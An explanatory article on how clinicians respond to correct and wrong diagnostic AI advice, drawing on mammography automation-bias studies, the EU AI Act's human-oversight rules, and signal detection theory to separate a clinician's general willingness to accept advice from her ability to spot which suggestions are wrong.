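# Knowing that an AI makes mistakes versus spotting which of its outputs are wrong: warnings, error rates and clinicians' judgement

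## Clinicians, AI advice and two kinds of mistake

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a medical image, test results or a written case history and suggests a finding, such as a mark on an X-ray, a risk score or a list of possible diseases. In most uses, a clinician sees the suggestion and then makes the final decision. The clinician therefore has to judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the software's suggestion is correct for that patient.

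All AI advice systems make mistakes, and most people who use them know it. They may have learned it from a trainer or a product manual, sometimes along with an error rate. But a radiologist can know that a system is wrong in one case out of ten without knowing whether it is wrong about the case on her screen. Psychologists who study how people use automated advice therefore measure awareness of errors and detection of errors separately.

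### Four outcomes

Suppose a radiologist is reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for a screening programme and sees nothing worrying in one case. The AI then marks a region in the left breast as suspicious. She looks again and either calls the woman back for further tests or leaves her until the next screening round. Whether her first reading or the AI was right may become clear only later, from a biopsy or from years of follow-up without cancer. Advice is correct if it matches this later finding, called the reference diagnosis, and wrong otherwise.

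Since the advice is either correct or wrong, and the radiologist either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | The AI helps, or confirms a sound judgement | Under-reliance |
| **Wrong advice** | Over-reliance | The clinician catches the AI's error |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In screening, either mistake can lead to a missed cancer or a needless recall, because leaving a mammogram unmarked is also a form of AI advice. A radiologist who over-relies on the AI may recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, or miss a cancer that the AI failed to mark. One who under-relies on it may miss a cancer by ignoring a correct mark, or recall a healthy woman whose mammogram the AI correctly left unmarked.

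Cases where the radiologist and the AI agree from the start are little help in judging reliance, because she would have given the same answer without the software. Cases where her first opinion differs from the AI's advice are more informative, because she has to choose between them. Rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though, because on a scale with several categories she can then pick another wrong one.

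Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. It differs from over-reliance, which is the outcome of accepting wrong advice, though researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. A radiologist might carefully examine a region marked by an AI, find that it looks like cancer, and recall a woman who turns out to be healthy. The radiologist has then accepted wrong advice without any automation bias. Another who accepts fifty correct suggestions without looking at the images has the bias but has not yet made a mistake. The tendency may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy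 fell to a similar extent under both labels.

Under-reliance attracts less attention, perhaps because nobody blames the software for advice that a doctor ignored. It still matters, because the advice is often good. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared two whole ways of working, so it doesn't show how often readers accepted or ignored individual suggestions, but its results suggest what a programme could lose if readers disregarded the AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also covers, fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored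 92%. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may have come from physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test that explanation.

### Wrong advice in mammography

An experiment published in May 2023 made automation bias a familiar topic in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative through benign and suspicious to highly suggestive of cancer, with extra codes for incomplete examinations and cancers already proven by biopsy.

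The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the average share of mammograms that each group put in the right category.

| Readers | Number | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

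The three groups performed almost alike when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong their results differed and all of them did badly. On average, inexperienced readers chose the right category in two or three of the 12 misleading cases, and very experienced readers in five or six. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers also leaned towards it more than the other two groups did. Experience seems to protect readers somewhat, although the estimate for the most experienced group is based on five people.

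Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so there is no figure for how the same radiologists would have scored alone. The gap between the columns compares cases with good advice to cases with bad advice. The percentages also count correct ratings rather than accepted suggestions. The 80% of misleading cases that inexperienced readers got wrong must include some where the reader distrusted the suggestion but chose a different wrong category.

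*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller 2026 simulation, found a similar but weaker effect. Radiology residents assessed breast-imaging cases alongside risk estimates written by a language model, some of them deliberately wrong. Residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mostly among residents early in their training and held steady among advanced residents.

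For the Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, from the breast screening programme of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, read the same 60 with Lunit's commercial software, which marks any region that it scores at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women who had none, so it was wrong on almost half of the cases.

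On the 14 cancers the software missed, median diagnostic sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom a reader correctly identifies) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The readers were experienced and had found most of these cancers without the software six weeks earlier. With the software, they made 0.44 eye fixations per second on these images, against 0.47 without it. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that they searched a little less hard when the software flagged nothing.

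False marks had a different effect. On the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly marked, readers' median specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when working alone, but only two did with the software on. The software's own marks on that image had scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, and such low scores may have reassured readers. Taib's team, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), offers another explanation, that readers reviewed false marks more quickly and superficially.

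A third possible explanation is that something made readers more reluctant to recall women in the second round. With the software on, they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, and a general reluctance would push both figures in the directions the researchers observed. Familiarity with the images could also have played a part, since every reader worked unaided first and with the software second. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against a purely general change, because gaze shifted only on cases where the software was wrong.

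Sánchez concludes that the two mammography experiments show bad advice can lead experienced readers to misread cases they would often have got right without it. Neither experiment gives a realistic estimate of harm in a working clinic, because the AI's advice was wrong far more often than that of products in use and no patient's care depended on the readings.

### Telling clinicians that the AI errs

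If clinicians trust software too much, the obvious response is to warn them. A warning costs little, and a hospital can issue one without changing the software or slowing anyone down. People also usually describe the problem as too much trust, so information that lowers trust sounds like the cure. Dratsch drew this lesson from his own results, telling AuntMinnie for *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) that radiologists could use them to be more critical of AI suggestions. Three years later, in an editorial published with the Nottingham study, the radiologist Paola Clauser asked for more awareness of automation bias among her colleagues and particular care in preparing residents.

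In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes *Radiology*, Dratsch also suggested showing users how confident the system is in each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Clauser also recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. Unlike a warning, these measures need a change to the product or continuing work by the hospital.

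The remedy also appears in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, be able to override it, and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, termed "automation bias" in the Act.

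*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes for checking that last requirement. One is a checklist, with an item confirming that someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI. The other is an experiment in which researchers watch overseers at work and record whether they notice erroneous outputs and correctly override them. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor who relies on them may assume that oversight works without evidence that it does. Experiments provide that evidence, but they take money and expertise, and their results may not carry over from one setting to another. A hospital could easily pass the checklist and fail the experiment if its staff know about automation bias but still miss errors.

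The duty does not yet apply to diagnostic devices. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules for AI in medical devices were due to apply in August 2027. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need were running late. It moved the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) also notes. The amendment also softened Article 4, which had obliged companies and other organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

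Article 14 may never apply to some diagnostic products in its present form. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements, including human oversight, where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for the Commission's detailed rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law. It would free AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later reapplied them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical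 inspection bodies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Whatever happens to the legal text, the case for raising awareness assumes that a radiologist who hears that the AI makes mistakes will look harder and so catch them. She might instead become more sceptical of everything the AI tells her, accepting less of both its correct and its incorrect advice without getting better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, has separate measures for these two changes. The criterion, c, measures her general willingness to follow advice, and discrimination, d′, measures her ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Several experiments have tested warnings using both correct and incorrect advice, so their results can be used to examine directly whether knowing that errors occur helps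 people find them.

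## Willingness to follow advice and ability to judge it

Statisticians and psychologists developed the modern form of signal detection theory in the early 1950s, partly to study how well people notice faint signals such as a quiet tone. A listener who says "yes" on almost every trial will catch nearly all the tones, but she may simply tend to say yes. To judge her hearing, an experimenter also has to count how often she says yes when there was no tone.

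The same problem arises with AI advice. A clinician who accepts almost every suggestion will accept almost every correct one, so only her response to the wrong ones shows whether she can tell the two apart.

### Two overlapping distributions

In the earlier example, a radiologist sees nothing worrying on a mammogram until the software marks a spot. When she looks again, she forms an impression of how likely the mark is to be right. She may base it on the shape of the spot, earlier images of the same breast and what she knows about how the software usually performs. The theory treats this impression as a point on a single scale from "surely wrong" to "surely right".

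If her impressions from many such disagreements were sorted by whether the advice later proved correct, those of correct advice would tend to be higher on the scale. The two groups would still overlap, because a small cancer and ordinary tissue can look alike. In the theory's simplest version, each group follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, and both have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of such a curve's width. Her discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and her impressions don't help her tell correct advice from incorrect advice. At a d′ of 3, they overlap only a little.

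The theory assumes that the clinician accepts advice when her impression of it lies above a threshold. The part of the correct-advice curve above the threshold is H, the share of correct advice she accepts. The part of the wrong-advice curve above it is F, the share of wrong advice she accepts. The same threshold applies to both curves, so if she raises it to accept less wrong advice, she also accepts less correct advice.

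The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres. She leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting if it is positive.

As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, H and F both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting these pairs with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is different for each value of d′. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal on which H equals F. As d′ grows, the curve bows further towards the top left corner, where a perfect judge would accept all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. The radiologist moves along her curve when only c changes, and to a different curve when d′ changes.

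### A worked example

A researcher can count H and F but cannot see the two distributions, so the calculation runs backwards from the rates to the curves. It relies on a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are:

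d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose the radiologist accepts 90% of the correct suggestions that contradict her and 60% of the wrong ones. z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25. Her d′ is therefore 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, so the two centres are about one standard deviation apart. Her c is −½(1.28 + 0.25), or about −0.77, so her threshold is well towards accepting. A d′ of 1.03 means that if she compared a correct suggestion with a wrong one, both drawn at random, the correct one would seem more right to her about 77% of the time.

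A colleague then tells her that the software makes more mistakes than she had thought. She becomes harder to persuade, and her threshold moves to c = −0.30, but she has learned nothing that would help her with any particular image. Rearranging the formulas gives the new rates, with Φ as the reverse of z, turning a position back into a proportion:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.81) ≈ 0.79

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.21) ≈ 0.42

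She now accepts 42% of the wrong advice instead of 60%, but she also accepts 79% of the correct advice instead of 90%. Her d′ is still 1.03, so she is no better at telling correct advice from wrong. Other thresholds on the same curve give other pairs of acceptance rates.

| Criterion, c | Correct advice accepted, H | Wrong advice accepted, F |
|---|---|---|
| −0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
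| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The table also shows why subtracting F from H is a poor substitute for d′. The difference is 0.30 in the top row and about 0.40 in the middle one, although the radiologist judges advice equally well in both. If F had dropped to 0.42 while H stayed at 0.90, d′ would have risen to 1.48. To achieve that, she would need information that helps her tell good suggestions from bad ones, such as an earlier scan showing that the marked spot has not changed for years.

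In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to ten datasets on people using AI advice, several of them medical. They count H and F only where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. The best threshold for a person is a separate matter, and depends partly on how often the AI is right.

### Judging the patient and judging the advice

Signal detection theory has been used for longer in medicine and in research on alarms, where the signal is usually the disease or the fault itself. Douer and Meyer (2019) follow that tradition in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treating the person and the machine as two detectors, each with its own d′ for the same event.

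In one of their experiments, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. They judged whether each rectangle came from a population of longer, defective items or shorter, intact ones, while a red or green light showed an automated aid's verdict. The researchers set the overlap between the two populations so that a student's own d′ was either 1 or 2.3, and they gave the aid a d′ of 1 or 2.3. Students with a d′ of 1 who had the better aid reached a combined d′ of 2.0, twice what they could manage alone but less than the 2.3 they would have reached by always following the light.

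Douer and Meyer measure trust by how far a person's threshold for calling an item defective shifts between a red and a green light. The students' thresholds shifted by about half the optimal amount. The combined d′ of 2.0 measures how well student and aid together sorted good items from bad, not how well the students could tell the aid's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

A clinician likewise has one d′ for detecting disease and another for detecting errors in advice, and the two can differ widely. A radiologist who finds 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women has a d′ of 2.12 for cancer. On the images where the software contradicts her, she might still accept half of the correct suggestions and half of the wrong ones, which is a d′ of 0 for advice. Either she or the software is wrong on each of these images, and the evidence that helps her on other images may not help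 her here. Conversely, a technician who could never read a mammogram unaided might know that the software tends to mark skin folds, and so catch some of its false marks.

The criterion also depends on what someone is judging. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, the response when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the response when the system stays silent. (Work on AI advice uses "reliance" for both.) Suppose a radiologist becomes more reluctant to recall anyone, one possible explanation for the results of the Nottingham mammography study. She will accept fewer of the software's marks and agree more often when it marks nothing. Her criterion for judging disease has moved, but her overall c for judging advice may stay the same because the two changes may cancel out. A study of a system that both marks and clears images should therefore report H and F separately for each kind of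 advice.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying signal detection theory to the advice instead of the patient. They argue that human oversight can reduce the risks of an AI system only if people reliably detect its errors, and that the theory is a good framework for studying whether they do. Sensitivity, which corresponds to d′, is an overseer's ability to detect errors. Response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. They suggest that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one.

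Their definition of error includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Whether an overseer was right to object to an output as unfair depends on the standard of fairness chosen. Diagnosis has a milder version of this problem. An error is easy to define when a biopsy settles the diagnosis. But when a panel of experts supplies the reference diagnosis, a clinician who correctly disagrees with the panel is scored as having accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice, so her measured d′ is too low.

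Langer and colleagues make a conceptual case, and others have since applied the theory to data. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, reports two online experiments on how well people check information extracted by an AI. Berger and colleagues also follow the proposal but reverse the labels. Langer's team treat the error as the signal, so a hit means rejecting wrong advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. Berger's team treat correct advice as the signal, so a hit means accepting correct advice, as in the formulas above.

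The two conventions give the same d′, but c changes sign. The radiologist who accepts 90% of correct and 60% of wrong advice rejects 10% of the correct and 40% of the wrong. With the error as the signal, her hit rate is 0.40 and her false-alarm rate 0.10, so her d′ is 1.03 and her c is +0.77. With correct advice as the signal, her d′ is also 1.03 and her c is −0.77. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which convention the researchers used, because a "liberal" overseer is quick to report errors under the first and quick to accept advice under the second.

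### What a study has to record

An experiment that presents only wrong advice cannot measure d′, because it gives no H, the rate at which clinicians follow correct advice. Researchers need to include correct advice in the same form in the same experiment, and to publish the rates at which clinicians follow correct and wrong advice.

Researchers also need to know what each clinician thought before seeing the advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor ignores its advice completely. Her own diagnosis happens to match the AI's in 60 of the 80 cases it gets right and 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Comparing only her final answers with the AI's would suggest that she followed 75% of the correct advice and 25% of the wrong advice, giving a d′ of 1.35 even though she never used the advice. Counting only the cases where her initial diagnosis differed from the AI's avoids this error.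 *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, raises the same objection to simple percentages of advice followed and ignored.

The most direct way to find the disagreements is to ask for a diagnosis, show the advice and then ask again. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had participants decide in two or more steps like this. In medicine, though, software often shows its output alongside the image from the start. Clinicians who have already given an answer may be more reluctant to change it, so both H and F could be lower in the experiment than in a clinic.

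When participants see the advice immediately, they give no first opinion, but the answers of a separate group working without AI can be used instead. If 60% of that group disagrees with the AI on a case, and only 24% of the group with advice does, then advice reduced disagreement by 36 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 0.60. Berger and colleagues use this calculation, which assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and gives an average for the group instead of a rate for each person. Dratsch's mammography experiment had neither first opinions nor an unaided group, so H and F in this sense cannot be calculated from it.

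### Small numbers, perfect scores and unequal spreads

Most experiments include little wrong advice, and F can be estimated only from wrong advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, people and AI disagreed on about a third of cases, and the AI both contradicted the person and was wrong in only 13% of all cases. At those rates, a reader of 100 cases would see about 21 correct and 13 wrong suggestions that contradict her own view. If her true H and F are 0.90 and 0.60, the standard error of her d′ is about 0.5, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 2. An improvement from 1.0 to 1.5 in a single reader would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

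Researchers can get around this by testing many readers, or by making the AI wrong more often than it would be in practice. More wrong advice gives a more stable estimate of F, but people who get wrong advice in every second or third case may well grow wary. Their c is then a poor guide to the c of clinicians whose software is rarely wrong.

Averaging H and F across clinicians before calculating d′ can make their judgement look worse than it is. For example, two clinicians both have a d′ of 1.03 if one has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.60 and the other has an H of 0.40 and an F of 0.10. Their average H of 0.65 and average F of 0.35 give a d′ of only 0.77. If a warning made some clinicians much more sceptical and did not affect others, pooling their answers could therefore make it look as though the warning had damaged their judgement. It is safer to calculate d′ for each person first, provided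 each has seen enough wrong advice.

Acceptance rates of 0 and 1 cause trouble because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The log-linear rule avoids this by adding half a case to the number of acceptances and one to the number of trials. A hearing-aid study, *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, gives the example of 24 hits in 24 trials, which becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98. *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition* uses another standard correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. This also turns 24 out of 24 into 0.98.

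When there are few trials, however, d′ depends heavily on the correction. Under the log-linear rule, a clinician who rejects all of 5 wrong suggestions has an F of 0.083, and one who rejects all of 50 has an F of 0.0098. If they have the same H, their d′ values differ by 0.95, although neither accepted a wrong suggestion. Comparisons between groups that saw different numbers of wrong suggestions are therefore unreliable if many participants scored perfectly.

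The assumption that both distributions have the same width may also fail. Some correct marks point to an obvious cancer that the radiologist overlooked, and others to changes too faint for her to see even on a second look, so her impressions of correct advice could vary more than her impressions of wrong advice. Suppose the correct-advice curve is 1.5 times as wide as the wrong-advice curve, and their centres are 1.5 of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart. With a lenient threshold she might have an H of 0.88 and an F of 0.60, for a d′ of 0.92. A stricter threshold on the same curves gives 0.75 and 0.31, for a d′ of 1.17. A researcher would conclude that her judgement had improved, when she had only become more sceptical. If the wrong-advice curve were wider, a stricter threshold would seem to make her judgement worse.

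One pair of H and F cannot reveal this problem, but participants' confidence ratings can. Each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold, so a single session yields several points on the ROC curve, and the shape of the curve shows whether the widths differ. Researchers can then use d_a, the distance between the centres divided by a kind of average of the two widths. *Visual processing*, a study of conscious perception that used d_a with an eight-point confidence scale, notes that d_a equals d′ when the widths are the same.

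### Other measures of reliance

Most research on AI advice does not report d′. In Raees and Papangelis' review, the most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 studies reported. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance, although some of these may have captured under-reliance in another form. Studies also report how often people agree with the AI (the agreement fraction) and how often they switch to its answer after initially disagreeing (the switch fraction).

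Agreement is the weakest of these as evidence about judgement. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), applied a range of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied a good deal between studies. Readers of MRI scans in particular held on to their first opinions, which reduced the AI's potential benefit.

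The switch fraction combines H and F into one number. Neither accuracy nor over-reliance is enough to tell whether c or d′ has changed. Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases on her own, an AI is right in 80%, and the diagnosis has only two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases both are right in 560, both are wrong in 60, only the AI is right in 240, and only the clinician is right in 140. Berger and colleagues calculate accuracy in this way, assuming that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The table starts from the radiologist's original rates of 0.90 and 0.60 and shows three ways she might change.

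| Clinician | Correct suggestions accepted (of 240) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 140) | Right final answers (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 216 | 84 | 832 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| More sceptical | 190 | 58 | 832 | 1.03 | −0.30 |
| A better judge | 216 | 58 | 858 | 1.50 | −0.53 |
| A better judge, and much more sceptical | 146 | 14 | 832 | 1.56 | 0.50 |

A fall in over-reliance from 84 cases to 58 could, on its own, mean that a clinician became more sceptical or that she became a better judge of the advice. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two either. It stays at 832 when she becomes more sceptical, and also in the last row, where her d′ rises by half but she rejects so much correct advice that her better judgement brings no overall gain. With different figures for her own accuracy and the software's, scepticism alone could raise or lower the total.

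Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately, and some saw a written explanation. Both additions led people to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the explanations also made their decisions more accurate. The AI was right three times out of four, so people could become more accurate by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

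Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that come much closer to H and F. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases that a person ended up getting right, out of those in which she was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept the right answer, out of those in which she was first right and the AI was wrong. When a question has only two answers, RAIR equals H and RSR equals 1 − F, so a reader can calculate d′ as z(RAIR) + z(RSR). With more categories, the match is looser. For example, if a radiologist and the software pick different wrong BI-RADS categories, that case counts towards F but not towards RSR.

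Schemmer and colleagues' own results show the advantage of having both figures. According to *Explain To Decide*, AI explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. Mishra and colleagues describe this as people adopting more correct advice without rejecting less wrong advice. Taken at face value, that means both d′ and willingness to accept advice rose. But a non-significant effect on RSR doesn't prove that RSR stayed the same, and a modest fall could cancel the gain in d′.

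Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each kind of failing reduces performance. They start from a contradiction in the usual vocabulary. Many human-AI teams do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people use the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these teams' mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people use it too much. Someone with a low d′ can fit both descriptions, because she rejects good advice and accepts bad advice in the same session.

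Guo and colleagues compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of suggestions but picks the best ones. Suppose the AI is right in six out of ten disagreements, and a participant accepts five correct suggestions and two wrong ones. She ends up with seven right answers. The ideal decision-maker, also accepting seven, would take all six correct suggestions and one wrong one, and get nine right. If he could accept any number, he would get all ten right. One of her three mistakes therefore comes from accepting too many suggestions, which they call reliance loss. The other two come from accepting the wrong ones, which they call discrimination loss.

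They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had given people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did accept more advice than was ideal, but nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis exaggerated how well anyone could do, because the researchers built its ideal decision-maker from the experiment's own results, including the right answers. They report that a more cautious version of the calculation supported the same conclusions.

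Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw the model's overall accuracy next to its prediction had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation, but a similar reliance loss. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review.

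## What a general warning or error rate can tell a clinician about one case

Lai and Tan's accuracy figure was identical for every hotel review, so it is hard to see how it could have helped anyone decide which predictions to believe. The same doubt hangs over a notice that a diagnostic AI makes mistakes, or a stated error rate of 10%. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A clinician's d′ rises only if she comes to treat correct and wrong suggestions more differently than before.
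2. She can treat two suggestions differently only if something she knows differs between them, such as the shape of the marked spot or the patient's history.
3. A general warning, or a single error rate, is the same for every suggestion.

It follows that neither can raise her d′ by itself, though either can change how much advice she accepts overall, which is c.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds:

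odds that the advice is correct, after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the AI is right, before the clinician considers the details of the case, depend on how often it is right when it contradicts her. The likelihood ratio comes from the case itself and is how many times more common an impression like hers is among correct suggestions than among wrong ones.

Suppose a radiologist is right in 80% of cases and believes the AI is right in 90%. If their errors are independent and there are two possible answers, she should expect the AI to contradict her correctly in 180 of every 1,000 cases and wrongly in 80. The prior odds that the AI is right when it contradicts her are therefore 2.25 to 1. Now suppose two of the AI's marks contradict her. One looks convincing, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the other looks doubtful, with a ratio of ½. The first has a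 90% chance of being correct and the second 53%, so she should accept both if the two kinds of mistake matter equally.

She then learns that the AI is right in only 70% of cases. It will contradict her correctly 140 times and wrongly 240 times. The chance that it is right when it contradicts her falls to 70% if its mark is convincing and 23% if the mark is doubtful. She should still accept the convincing mark but reject the doubtful one.

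The error rate has therefore given her information about each mark, and she was right to change one decision because of it. But she multiplied both odds by the same number, so she still ranks the convincing mark as more credible than the doubtful one. Her ROC curve depends only on how she ranks suggestions by credibility, so it stays the same, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

Guo and colleagues separate the same two steps and suggest different remedies for each. For someone who misjudges how often an AI is right, they suggest reporting its accuracy on test data that its developers kept out of training. For someone who knows the accuracy but still follows the AI's wrong suggestions, they propose better incentives, better displays of information, or procedures that make people think before they accept an answer.

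### The best threshold

A warning that only moves the threshold can still be worth having. The radiologist should accept a suggestion when the expected harm of accepting it is smaller than the expected harm of rejecting it. Combined with Bayes' rule, this gives β*, the lowest likelihood ratio at which she should accept:

ln β* = ln[P(advice wrong) / P(advice right)] + ln[cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting correct advice]

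To turn this into a criterion, place the centres of the two normal curves at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other at the point c gives a likelihood ratio of e^(c·d′), so ln β = c × d′. The best criterion is therefore:

c* = ln β* / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) uses the same formula to compare people's thresholds with ideal ones.

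For the radiologist with a d′ of 1.03 who weights misses and false alarms equally, c* is ln(80/180)/1.03 ≈ −0.79 when the AI is right in 90% of cases and ln(240/140)/1.03 ≈ +0.52 when it is right in 70%. The table includes only the cases where she and the AI disagree.

| AI right in | Contradicting suggestions that are wrong | Best c | H at best c | F at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 17% | −1.51 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
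| 90% | 31% | −0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 63% | +0.52 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

With the 90% system, the threshold that gives her the most correct diagnoses also leads her to accept 61% of its wrong suggestions. A researcher who counted only those would call her over-reliant. If the system is right in only 70% of cases and she keeps the same threshold, she will get 781 cases in 1,000 right, fewer than the 800 she would manage alone. The best threshold for that system would raise her total to 834, even though she would be no better at judging any single mark. If she treats a 90% system as a 70% one, her total falls from 914 to 877, below the 900 she would get by letting the AI decide every case.

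The second column shows how easy it is to misread a stated error rate. An AI that is wrong in 10% of all cases is wrong in 31% of the cases where it contradicts this radiologist, because she agrees with most of its correct answers. The figure also depends on the clinician's skill. When the same AI contradicts a resident who is right in 70% of cases, it is wrong 21% of the time, and when it contradicts an expert who is right in 95%, it is wrong 68% of the time. Given the same error rate, the resident should therefore lean towards accepting the AI's answer when they disagree, and the expert towards rejecting it. If the clinician and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult cases, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of those disagreements than the table shows.

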